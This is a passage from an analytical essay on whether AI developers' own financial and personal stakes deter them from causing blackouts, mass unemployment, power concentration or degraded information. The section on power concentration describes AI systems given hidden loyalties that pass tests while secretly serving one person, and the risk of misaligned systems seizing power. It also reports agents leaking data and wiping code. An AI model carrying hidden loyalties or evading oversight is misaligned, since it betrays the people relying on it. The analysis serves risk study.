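Lawsuits could still move more of the cost onto CrowdStrike. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and put its loss at $550 million, less $50 million it saved on fuel, according to Gizmodo. CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the company's liability should be under $10 million and asked why other airlines had recovered so much faster. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*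 (2025). Delta says CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. But Delta's contract with CrowdStrike will probably limit any damages to single-digit millions, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. The case was still open in March 2026.

If Delta won the full $500 million and insurers covered none of it, CrowdStrike's share of the estimated harm would rise from 3.4% to about 13%. If the contract limit holds, the share will hardly change.

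Other plaintiffs have had less success in court. A federal judge dismissed airline passengers' lawsuit in June 2025 because a federal law on airlines overrides the state laws they had relied on. Their appeal was pending in March 2026. Another judge dismissed a claim by shareholders in January 2026, and they didn't challenge the decision. CrowdStrike has offered settlements to some customers, but it describes the amounts as immaterial and says its insurance will cover all of them. United Airlines may have recovered more. In Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*, United's insurer claims that third parties have already compensated the airline in full, but the insurer has a reason to say so because it is trying to avoid a payment.

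CrowdStrike has also promised to cover the legal costs, judgments and settlements that its directors and certain executives incur through their work, and it carries insurance for this. The people who decide how carefully to test an update are therefore unlikely to pay an airline's losses from grounded flights themselves, though they could still lose their jobs or lose money on their shares.

AI companies could limit their losses in the same ways, including through contracts with low liability caps, insurance, and promises to protect their executives. They would be better placed than CrowdStrike, whose software crashed the computers directly, because a company whose model helped a hacker could blame the hacker and perhaps the victim's poor security. But if a patient died in a blackout, the AI company's contract with the electricity company couldn't limit what it owed to the patient, who never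 signed anything. Nobody knows how courts would treat such a claim. The CrowdStrike outage is therefore only a rough guide to the cost of an attack, but it shows that a company can cause billions of dollars of damage, pay a few per cent of it, and be selling more than ever two years later.

It also shows that a commercial motive for caution has limits. CrowdStrike sent out the faulty update even though its business depended on keeping its customers' computers working, which gave it a strong reason to avoid a public failure.

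### Comparing the two

Suppose the developer in the example also owns $1 billion of shares in his company, and a long national blackout would permanently reduce their value by a tenth. If his next step adds one percentage point to the chance of such a blackout, his expected loss is $1 million. That is more than twice his expected loss from the same added chance of a pandemic that kills one person in ten. He would therefore have a stronger selfish reason to prevent the blackout, which he would almost certainly survive, than to prevent a pandemic that kills 800 million people.

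An engineer who valued her life at $10 million and owned $1 million of shares would instead have more at stake in the pandemic (about $4,300) than in the blackout ($1,000). Neither amount would matter much to someone with a well-paid job at an AI company. The figures are invented, but they suggest that business losses could influence founders more than fear of infection does, at least for pandemics well short of extinction.

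Companies also get more practice with cyberattacks than with engineered pandemics. Jackson lists incidents in which AI agents leaked sensitive information, disrupted commercial services and wiped companies' code. Engineers can learn from these incidents, but there may be no small engineered epidemic before a large one.

Holding back a model is probably also more useful against cyberattacks than against pandemics. If a company discovers that its new model can break into widely used software, it can delay the release for some weeks while the software's owners fix the flaws. Some owners will be slow, but many systems will be safer by the time a rival releases a similar model. The same delay would do much less against a pathogen, because developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes far longer than installing an update.

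A deadly pandemic might also cause the grid to fail without any attack, because it would kill power-station and network staff or keep them at home. Developers working from home would then lose the electricity and internet connections that had let them stay there.

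## Do developers lose anything if AI causes mass unemployment?

Mass unemployment could make AI companies richer, because replacing paid workers is part of what they sell, whereas a long blackout would cost them money. Developers would also face little physical danger, apart from any violence by people who blamed them. If anything about mass unemployment restrains them, it is probably their stake in the wider society.

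### What founders and staff own

When Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026, the public learned a lot about what AI developers own. Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds at about $93.5 billion, from 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

Published valuations of Anthropic differ. *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Scripps News, 2026) gives $1.5 trillion at the offer price, while *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives $1.27 trillion at the end of the first day, even though the share price had risen by then. The $1.5 trillion figure is probably the "fully diluted" valuation mentioned in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026), which also counts shares that staff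 and others have a right to but don't hold yet.

Each of the seven founders kept about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion the day after the debut, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. Each also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, and no later fall in the share price can affect that money. The company's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held a total of $232 billion (Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), an average of about $44 million, though early staff raise that average a lot. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees, about half, have more than $10 million each.

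AI companies can also make money by helping people do more in the jobs they have, and nobody knows how much of Anthropic's valuation depends on replacing workers. But the developer in the earlier examples, who owns $1 billion of shares in his company, could easily profit from mass unemployment. If it happened because employers everywhere were buying AI, and their purchases raised the value of his shares by a quarter, he would gain $250 million. The bracket in the first section's inequality, his own loss minus his own gain, would be negative. A step that added one percentage point to the chance of mass unemployment would be worth $2.5 million to him, on top of whatever else it earned.

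The 25% is invented. The true figure depends on how much of the damage AI companies would themselves suffer, and it could be negative.

### Jobs at the end of 2026

Mass unemployment has not happened. The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to the trade publication HRD America, although payrolls fell by 6,000 that month.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, a little over 0.1% of American jobs. The count leaves out jobs lost because companies stopped hiring or didn't replace people who left, and it may include cuts that companies would have made anyway but blamed on AI. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.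 Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the normal trend would imply, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

The effect on hiring may be larger. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the institute considers AI a possible cause. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Unemployment can stay low despite this, because a graduate who wanted an office job but now works in a hospital is still employed. The estimate depends on the old trend being the right comparison, and higher interest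 rates or over-hiring during the pandemic could explain some of the gap.

Young people seem to be having the most trouble finding work. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, and thinks AI may be partly responsible.

Goldman's economists forecast that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and they think companies will probably wait for a recession to make the layoffs, as they did with earlier automation (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). They expect the larger effects after 2027 (Cameron, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). Developers have already received much of the gain, and any losses from mass unemployment would come years later.

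### The layoff trap

The main economic argument that developers would lose too is that people without wages buy less. If AI put enough people out of work, the companies that replaced them would run short of customers. One might expect those companies to foresee this and stop replacing workers.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, show why they might not. In their model, several equal firms sell to the same pool of workers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending is spread across all the firms. If the saving is *s*, the lost spending is *ℓ* and there are *N* firms, the firm's own gain from automating a job is

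*s − ℓ/N*

while the gain to each firm, per job, if they all automate is only *s − ℓ*.

Suppose ten firms each employ 1,000 people at $100,000 a year, and AI can do each job for $40,000. Replacing a worker then saves $60,000 a year. Suppose also that workers spend 80% of their pay on the ten firms' products and find no other income if they lose their jobs. Each lost job then costs the ten firms together $80,000 a year in sales.

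If one of the ten firms replaces all its workers, it saves $60 million. Total sales fall by $80 million, split evenly, so each firm loses $8 million in revenue and the one that automated ends up $52 million better off. If all ten automate, each saves $60 million but loses $80 million in sales, leaving it $20 million worse off than if none had. A firm that held back while the other nine automated would lose $72 million. Whatever the others do, a firm is $52 million better off automating than holding back.

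The number of firms matters a good deal.

| Number of equal firms | Lost sales each firm bears per job it automates | Its own gain per job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80,000 | −$20,000 |
| 2 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| 10 | $8,000 | $52,000 |
| 100 | $800 | $59,200 |

A monopolist would keep its workers because it would bear the whole loss from replacing them. With just two firms, both automate. The ten firms could agree to hold back, but each would gain $52 million by breaking the agreement, so someone would have to enforce it. Foreseeing the loss wouldn't stop them either. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

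The example assumes that nobody who loses a job finds another. If displaced workers recovered half of their lost pay, the lost sales would be $40,000 a job, and all ten firms would profit from automating together. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider a version in which each further job is harder to automate than the last. On their illustrative figures, where AI costs 30% of a wage and displaced workers recover 30% of their income, firms in a very competitive market replace twice as many workers as would maximize their own profits.

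Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model pessimistically assumes that the firms' owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products. Of the $100,000 that a worker no longer earns, $60,000 goes to the firm's owners and $40,000 to whoever supplies the AI. Sales fall by as much as $80,000 only if those people spend almost none of it on the ten firms' products. The problem shrinks when owners spend more, but it doesn't disappear under assumptions the two researchers consider realistic. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet seen layoffs on the scale their model needs.

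### Customers bear the loss first

Developers benefit from the trap that hurts the ten firms in the example, because they sell the AI that the firms buy. If all ten firms automate, they are together $200 million a year worse off, while the developers take in $400 million a year.

The lost sales barely reduce what customers will pay for AI, either. One of the ten firms would pay up to $92,000 to automate a job, which is the $100,000 wage it saves minus the $8,000 of its own sales that it loses. Competition among AI suppliers would probably push the price well below that. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the problem to be worst in industries with many small competitors rather than among dominant technology firms.

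AI companies would lose revenue if their customers went bankrupt. A firm that made a profit of $15 million before automation couldn't survive a loss of $20 million a year for long. The lost revenue could be serious for an AI company with large fixed costs. Tsoukalas told Cameron that Anthropic had only just begun to make an operating profit, on thin margins, and had committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. A deep slump might therefore ruin an AI company that had at first done very well from the layoffs.

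But one AI company could do little to prevent the slump. Suppose five suppliers shared the $400 million equally and one refused to sell software that replaces workers. It would lose $80 million a year, the ten firms would buy from the other four, and just as many people would lose their jobs. The shared-fate argument fails its fourth test here, unless one company's restraint leads others or a government to act.

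### Taxes on AI

A government could make AI companies pay for the damage, which is probably the main way unemployment could cost developers money. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys politicians' proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to pay into a fund for workers and infrastructure. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

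A tax like Sanders's could cost founders a lot. If a founder's shares rose by 25% and the government then took a fifth of them, the tax would cancel the whole gain. High unemployment would presumably make voters more likely to support such a tax, so a selfish developer has some reason to fear high unemployment.

It would be a poor deterrent, though, if the company owed the same amount however many jobs its products replaced. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas similarly argue that taxing profits wouldn't deter firms from automating. If one plan earns a firm $52 million more than another, the firm will prefer it at any tax rate below 100%. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would help people who lost their jobs but wouldn't change the firm's choice either.

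The policy that works in the model is a tax on each automated job, equal to the losses the firm imposes on its rivals, which is $72,000 in the example. A firm that automated a job would save $60,000, lose $8,000 in sales and pay $72,000 in tax, so it would keep the worker. This tax would hurt AI suppliers far more than the lost demand does. The most a customer would pay to automate a job would fall from $92,000 to $20,000, which is less than the suppliers charge.

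No government in the United States has adopted a tax like this, and it would be difficult to run. Faivre and Cen warn that it is hard to define what counts as AI, that companies can move their computing to places with lower taxes, and that the industry may influence the rules. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that a tax in one country could push automation abroad. However, Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, which makes a tax more achievable than many other kinds of AI law.

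### Their own jobs

AI could also replace the people who build it. Lichtenberg reports that young technology workers already have a higher unemployment rate than technology workers in general. But someone with $44 million of shares who withdrew 2% a year would have $880,000 a year to live on. Her shares might also rise if a model did her job well.

Recruits whose shares haven't vested and contractors with no shares have much more to fear from mass unemployment than founders, who could lose their salaries without financial hardship. But the founders have the most say over what the company builds, and the recruits and contractors have the least, so the threat of unemployment seems to be a very weak restraint on the industry.

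### Why warn people about your own product?

Some company heads describe job losses in stronger terms than the labour-market figures support. Amodei has said the disruption will be "unusually painful" and much faster and broader than earlier technological shocks. He has also warned that AI could wipe out huge swaths of white-collar jobs, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*. Faivre and Cen note that he has stressed the role of taxes in redistributing money if AI displaces workers. Altman has proposed an American Equity Fund to share the gains from owning AI, and OpenAI revived the idea in a recent policy paper.

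Warnings like these seem bad for business. Only 26% of voters in an NBC News poll had a positive view of AI, and several chief executives of AI companies told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban the technology.

But warnings that alarm the public can appeal to investors and employers. A chief executive who says his product could replace half an office is also telling employers how much they could save. Axios quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, as calling the talk "part fundraising" and "part justifying their existence", with probably a little ego as well. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said some executives argue the warnings reflect genuine concern. Both explanations can be true, since an executive can believe a warning and also profit from giving it.

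Calls for redistribution don't settle whether developers would lose from mass unemployment either. In the layoff model, a basic income paid from general taxes raises every firm's sales without slowing automation. An AI company would benefit because its customers would stay solvent and keep buying, and other taxpayers would cover much of the cost.

The founders' promise to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares is better evidence that they care about other people, because keeping it would cost each of them about $16 billion at the share price after the debut. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the promises aren't legally binding. Even a founder who kept the promise would have about $4 billion in shares left, which would still rise and fall with the company's value.

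Anthropic also has a legal duty that most companies lack. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as a public benefit corporation it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Those people could include workers whose jobs its software replaces, so its directors would have a lawful reason to give up some profit for them, though the duty doesn't specify how much. A company head who supported a tax on each automated job would give stronger evidence of concern, since that tax would take money from the sales that cause the harm.

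## Who among the developers would lose if AI concentrates power?

Mass unemployment would leave most developers richer or unharmed, but a concentration of power would benefit some and harm others. A few might end up ruling a country, and others could lose their companies or their freedom to those few. Whether the risk of concentrated power deters a developer therefore depends on who they expect to win.

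### Ruling without helpers

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to collect taxes and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways this protects the public. A government can't do too much harm to the people its soldiers and police come from, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else did. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse particular orders. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance weaken both protections, and might let a government stop a protest before it had any effect.

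Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, argue that a small group could also use AI to take power it doesn't already have. A leader could replace staff or soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader, leaving nobody to refuse orders. Someone could give a system a hidden loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests but secretly serves one person. If that system helped train later models, it might pass the loyalty on to them, and the armed forces might eventually buy one. Or a few people could have sole use of the strongest systems, which would give them the equivalent of a huge staff of planners, hackers and weapons designers. A plotter might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening.

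*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a few insiders could gain sole use of a company's AI. In its scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the next model before its release and gradually start using it for their own ends. Mills (2026) writes in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of leading companies already consider certain models too powerful ever to release. Withholding such a model protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but it also makes a few insiders its only users.

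### If company heads take power

Company heads who carry out a coup would gain from the catastrophe, so the bracket in the first section's inequality is negative for them. A selfish plotter would have only failure to fear.

Suppose the developer from the earlier examples values ruling a country at $10 billion. If he tried and failed, he would lose his life, which he values at $1 billion, and his $1 billion of shares. On those figures, he should try if his chance of success is above one in six. In practice he would probably want much better odds, because people want more money for each percentage point of risk when the chance of death is five in six than when it is small.

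If someone planning a coup needs 20 accomplices and each has a 10% chance of informing the police, there is only a 12% chance that nobody informs, so he doesn't try. If AI does most of the work and he needs just three accomplices, that chance rises to 73%. The plot could still fail in other ways, but much of the plotter's risk comes from having to trust so many people.

He would have to trust the AI instead. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* expects that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, since the plotter couldn't easily use humans to control them during the coup. But if our developer put the chance of an AI takeover at 50%, he would still give himself about a 36% chance of ending up in charge.

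There is no public evidence that the head of any AI company wants to rule a country, and most people would presumably be horrified by the idea. But someone who seized power might see it as keeping power away from somebody worse rather than as a coup.

Most of the company's staff would lose. If ten people at a company the size of Anthropic took part in seizing power, about 5,290 employees would be left out. The new rulers would decide what those employees' shares were worth, and the employees might be in more danger than ordinary citizens because they would know how to build a competing system. The rulers would have the same reason to move quickly against other AI companies, by seizing their computers and perhaps arresting their leaders.

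### If a government takes power with a company's models

A government that used a company's models to escape the control of elections and courts would need the company's help at first. The company's leaders might benefit from guaranteed contracts and protection from competitors. But a ruler who depended on AI would also worry that the people who trained it had kept some control over it. The ruler could respond by taking over the models and data centres and replacing the company's leaders, or by watching those leaders closely. The engineers could probably keep their jobs if they obeyed and the ruler trusted them. Other AI companies would survive only if the ruler wanted a second supplier.

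Nothing like this has happened in the United States, where courts and elections still constrain the government. But the government used its power against Anthropic twice in 2026, and both episodes give some idea of how well a company could resist.

#### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic sold Claude for national-security work, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant risk to the department's supply chain, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over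 Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this sequence from a later court opinion.

A ruler would need something close to the two prohibited uses to govern without the cooperation of soldiers and police. The contract terms therefore limited a ruler's power in the way a soldier's refusal to obey does, but to a much smaller extent.

The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August a federal judge in California struck down the blacklisting (Weinger 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work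 the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This is a version of the worry about hidden loyalties, in which the government is a customer that can't be sure whose wishes the model will follow.

In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case.

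Anthropic was independent enough to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and it survived. Four days after the ruling, Amodei was at the White House with other AI executives, and the company's stock-market listing went ahead in November. But his refusal covered only Anthropic's own models. Hegseth wanted the same terms in the Pentagon's other AI contracts, and the Pentagon could look for another supplier that would accept them.

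The government also imposed this penalty because Anthropic refused to allow a use of its model. Any company with something to lose has now seen that such a refusal can bring a penalty. Nobody in the dispute was penalized for building a model capable of running mass surveillance.

#### The June withdrawal order

Anthropic was less able to resist three months later. On June 12, it received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

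The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

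The government didn't publish the order or explain its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the order most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department had often used this power for chip sales to China, but never so broadly. It ended the restrictions on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

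Because of the earlier dispute, some people suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether officials were motivated by safety or wanted to "crush a company" they disliked. But OpenAI came under pressure too. On June 26 it confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration has since written a framework for testing new models, which Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes as voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

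An American AI company therefore has little control over whether it can sell its best models. This is somewhat reassuring about a coup by company heads, because a working government could shut down much of their business at short notice, but less so about a coup by the government itself.

The order didn't give officials either model. But as Anthropic described it, American employees could presumably keep using both while the public couldn't, and with GPT-5.6 the government had a say in which customers got access. Both measures may have been sensible protection against hackers, but they also came closer to the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

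Unlike the Pentagon dispute, the June order penalised a company for releasing something the government considered unsafe. Companies may respond with stronger safeguards, but they have no new reason to stop building more capable models for their own use.

### If a rival wins

A company or country might also gain control just by getting ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could grow even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose a group's output doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second and grows eightfold in the third. A group that starts a year earlier is twice as large as its rival after one year, four times after two and eight times after three. If output only doubled each year, the leader would stay twice as large. A leader that had pulled far ahead could make its position permanent by buying up scarce minerals, chip materials and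 the best sites for power stations before others realised how valuable they were.

The leaders of a losing company would have less and less bargaining power. If a domestic competitor won, they might only become irrelevant, and many of their staff could find jobs with the winner. If a hostile foreign state gained control, it might confiscate the company and imprison its leaders, particularly if they had worked for their own country's military. Engineers with useful skills might fare better, though they might not have much choice about where they worked.

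Someone afraid of all this might be expected to slow down, but in a race the fear can push the other way. In Tan's model, extinction cancels out of the decision to launch first because it costs both players the same. The cost of living under a rival's rule falls only on the loser, so it doesn't cancel. If a rival's successful launch would cost the loser *L*, and the follower gets none of the prize, launching first is better when

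*V + L > I / p*

With a launch cost of 1 and a 90% chance of safety, the right-hand side is 1.11, so a developer who would lose 5 under a rival's rule should launch first even if winning is worth nothing. If each developer would also lose 100 in a catastrophe, he expects to lose 11 by launching and 14.5 by letting the rival launch, although both would be better off if neither launched.

Amodei has used similar reasoning about weapons. Mills reports that in February, the month Amodei refused Hegseth's terms, Amodei said fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first. He was talking about defending a country rather than himself, but the fear that a rival will win still encourages building the dangerous technology.

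Fear of being ruled by someone else can restrain a developer who doubts that his company will keep control of what it builds. Suppose he would lose his life and shares if anyone else took power, and he values them at $2 billion in total. If his next model makes a rival's win one percentage point less likely, that is worth $20 million to him. If it also makes his own government two points more likely to commandeer the model and take power, he expects to lose $40 million, so on this count he is better off not building it. The events of 2026 should make company heads take the risk of commandeering more seriously, but they would still have to weigh it against the profit from the model.

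### Could people inside the company stop it?

People often reply that boards, employees, courts and the companies' own commitments would prevent insiders from taking over. Self-interest helps, because thousands of employees would lose from a takeover and so have a personal reason to stop the few who would gain.

OpenAI's staff showed how much influence they had in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A united workforce could presumably have forced a chief executive out as well, but these employees used their power to restore one, and the board couldn't make its decision last even though it had the legal authority to remove him.

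Employees have this influence because the company needs them. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Engineers still direct and review that work, so a mass resignation would seriously damage the company today. It would matter less if AI took over those tasks too. Employees also can't object to an AI's hidden loyalty if they don't know it exists.

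Courts are slow compared with a coup. The Californian judge ruled for Anthropic about six months after the company's dispute with the government began, and the ruling was useful only because officials still had to take court orders seriously. Lawsuits can uncover a company's private plans, but this may take years.

Some commitments apply to the model itself. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, says Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules of this kind. If the training works, the AI could refuse an order as a soldier can. But someone with enough control over training could produce a version without the rule, so Davidson and colleagues also want audits for hidden loyalties and security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering.

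A government may not want a model that can refuse orders. Katsas accepted, as a reason for exclusion, the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic would design Claude to withhold work. The ability to refuse could protect the public from an illegitimate order, but it could also make the model look unreliable to a lawful customer.

### Handing over power voluntarily

Employees would be less likely to resist if they thought AI ought to have the power. In November 2026 Mills reported, citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees had come to believe humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people, keeping humans in charge might be irrational or even unethical. A company slide from several years earlier, which emerged in litigation,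 described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distributed resources to people. He added that there would be many cases where humans should stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and neither named Anthropic.

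According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Amodei responded the same day the report appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He said he opposed letting AI govern but thought it could do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks. Some of those remarks fit his distinction between tasks and government well, since a safety system that brakes a train doesn't rule anyone. The distinction is harder to apply to an AI that decides how much money people get, although Amodei had presented that as a possibility rather than a plan.

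He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as reported by Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. The rivals' statements do serve their interests. If people handed important decisions to an AI, the company that trained it could influence what it decided. Wang and Altman would lose influence if that AI were Claude, while Anthropic's leaders could gain a great deal without a coup. An Anthropic employee who sincerely thought the result would be good for humanity would have even less reason to resist, because they would not see it as a catastrophe.

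## What does degraded public information cost the companies that add to it?

Employees, courts and voters can resist someone seizing power only if they can find out what that person is doing. They couldn't do that reliably if false or machine-made content became so common that people no longer agreed on basic facts or knew whom to trust.

There is no accepted point at which degraded public information goes from a nuisance to a catastrophe. A reasonable test is whether people can still settle a question when they need to. Someone who reads ten machine-written recipes before finding a good one has lost a few minutes. It would be a catastrophe if much of a country accepted no evidence about who had won an election, or ignored a genuine evacuation order.

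This could happen even without a large increase in falsehoods. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who can't tell human writing from machine writing may discount everything they read online. Liars would benefit, because a politician caught on video could say the video was fake.

### How much of the web is machine-made

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from a public archive of the web and corrected for the detectors' error rates. They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025, nearly twice as fast as in the previous two years.

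| Pages in August 2026 | Share containing AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| Least-linked 90% of sites | 27.5% |
| Most-linked sites | 11.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |

A page counts as AI text whether AI invented a story or just tidied up a shopkeeper's English, so these figures don't measure how much harm the text does. Dolezal and colleagues looked for that harm. They found that AI had written or helped to write about 35% of newly published English-language websites by mid-2025, but months with more AI text did not have significantly more false statements. They found clearer evidence that AI-written sites were much more cheerful than other sites and resembled each other more in meaning.

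The test for false statements was small, though. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, fifty people checked claims from five articles each, which covers about 250 websites, or eight for each month of the study. A sample that size could easily miss a moderate rise in errors. The test also counted only claims that outside sources clearly refuted, so it would have missed vague or misleading pages. Most of the American adults whom Dolezal and colleagues surveyed thought they were seeing more falsehoods, and their trust may be falling even if they are wrong.

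Video looks worse. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, opened a new TikTok account and classed 59% of the recommended videos as AI "slop", low-quality material made with AI to collect views. That was about three times YouTube's rate (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*). A new account has little viewing history to guide TikTok's recommendations, so other users may see less slop. Much slop is too silly to mislead anyone, but some is meant to be believed. AI-made "news" channels on YouTube have drawn huge audiences with invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-voting states (Stan, 2026, *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom*).

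By the test above, this is still a nuisance, though a fast-growing one.

### Who pays for it

Developers' survival stake is close to zero, because bad information endangers lives only indirectly, for example if people ignored health advice in a pandemic.

Developers also bear a tiny share of the other costs. Suppose bad information cost each of 260 million American adults $1,000 a year, and one company's tools caused 1% of the problem. The company would do $2.6 billion of damage a year, and the developer who runs it would bear $10 of that.

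A court would struggle to make the company pay the rest of the cost, because people may form a false belief over several years and from hundreds of posts. Even a single post involves the company that trained the model, the person who told it what to write, and the platform that recommended the result.

Customers are unlikely to punish the company either. Askell and colleagues explain that buyers normally push firms towards safety, because they pay less for a product that might hurt them. But someone who buys a video generator to run a fake news channel wants the videos to be convincing, and the viewers they fool are not the company's customers.

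### What the companies earn

Kling, a video generator from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, brought in 650 million yuan (roughly $90 million) in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier. The research firm Sacra, which reports that figure, estimates that Kling's annualized sales had reached $500 million by March. Both businesses and individual creators pay for Kling, and nobody knows how much of the money comes from videos that mislead people.

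Selling AI video generators is not always good business. OpenAI closed its generator, Sora, in the first half of 2026 because of commercial difficulties, according to *三条路线、一个赛点* (王, 2026). Even Kuaishou's Kling provided only about 1% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, based on figures in The Standard's *Kuaishou Technology posts 167pc rise in net profit for nine months*.

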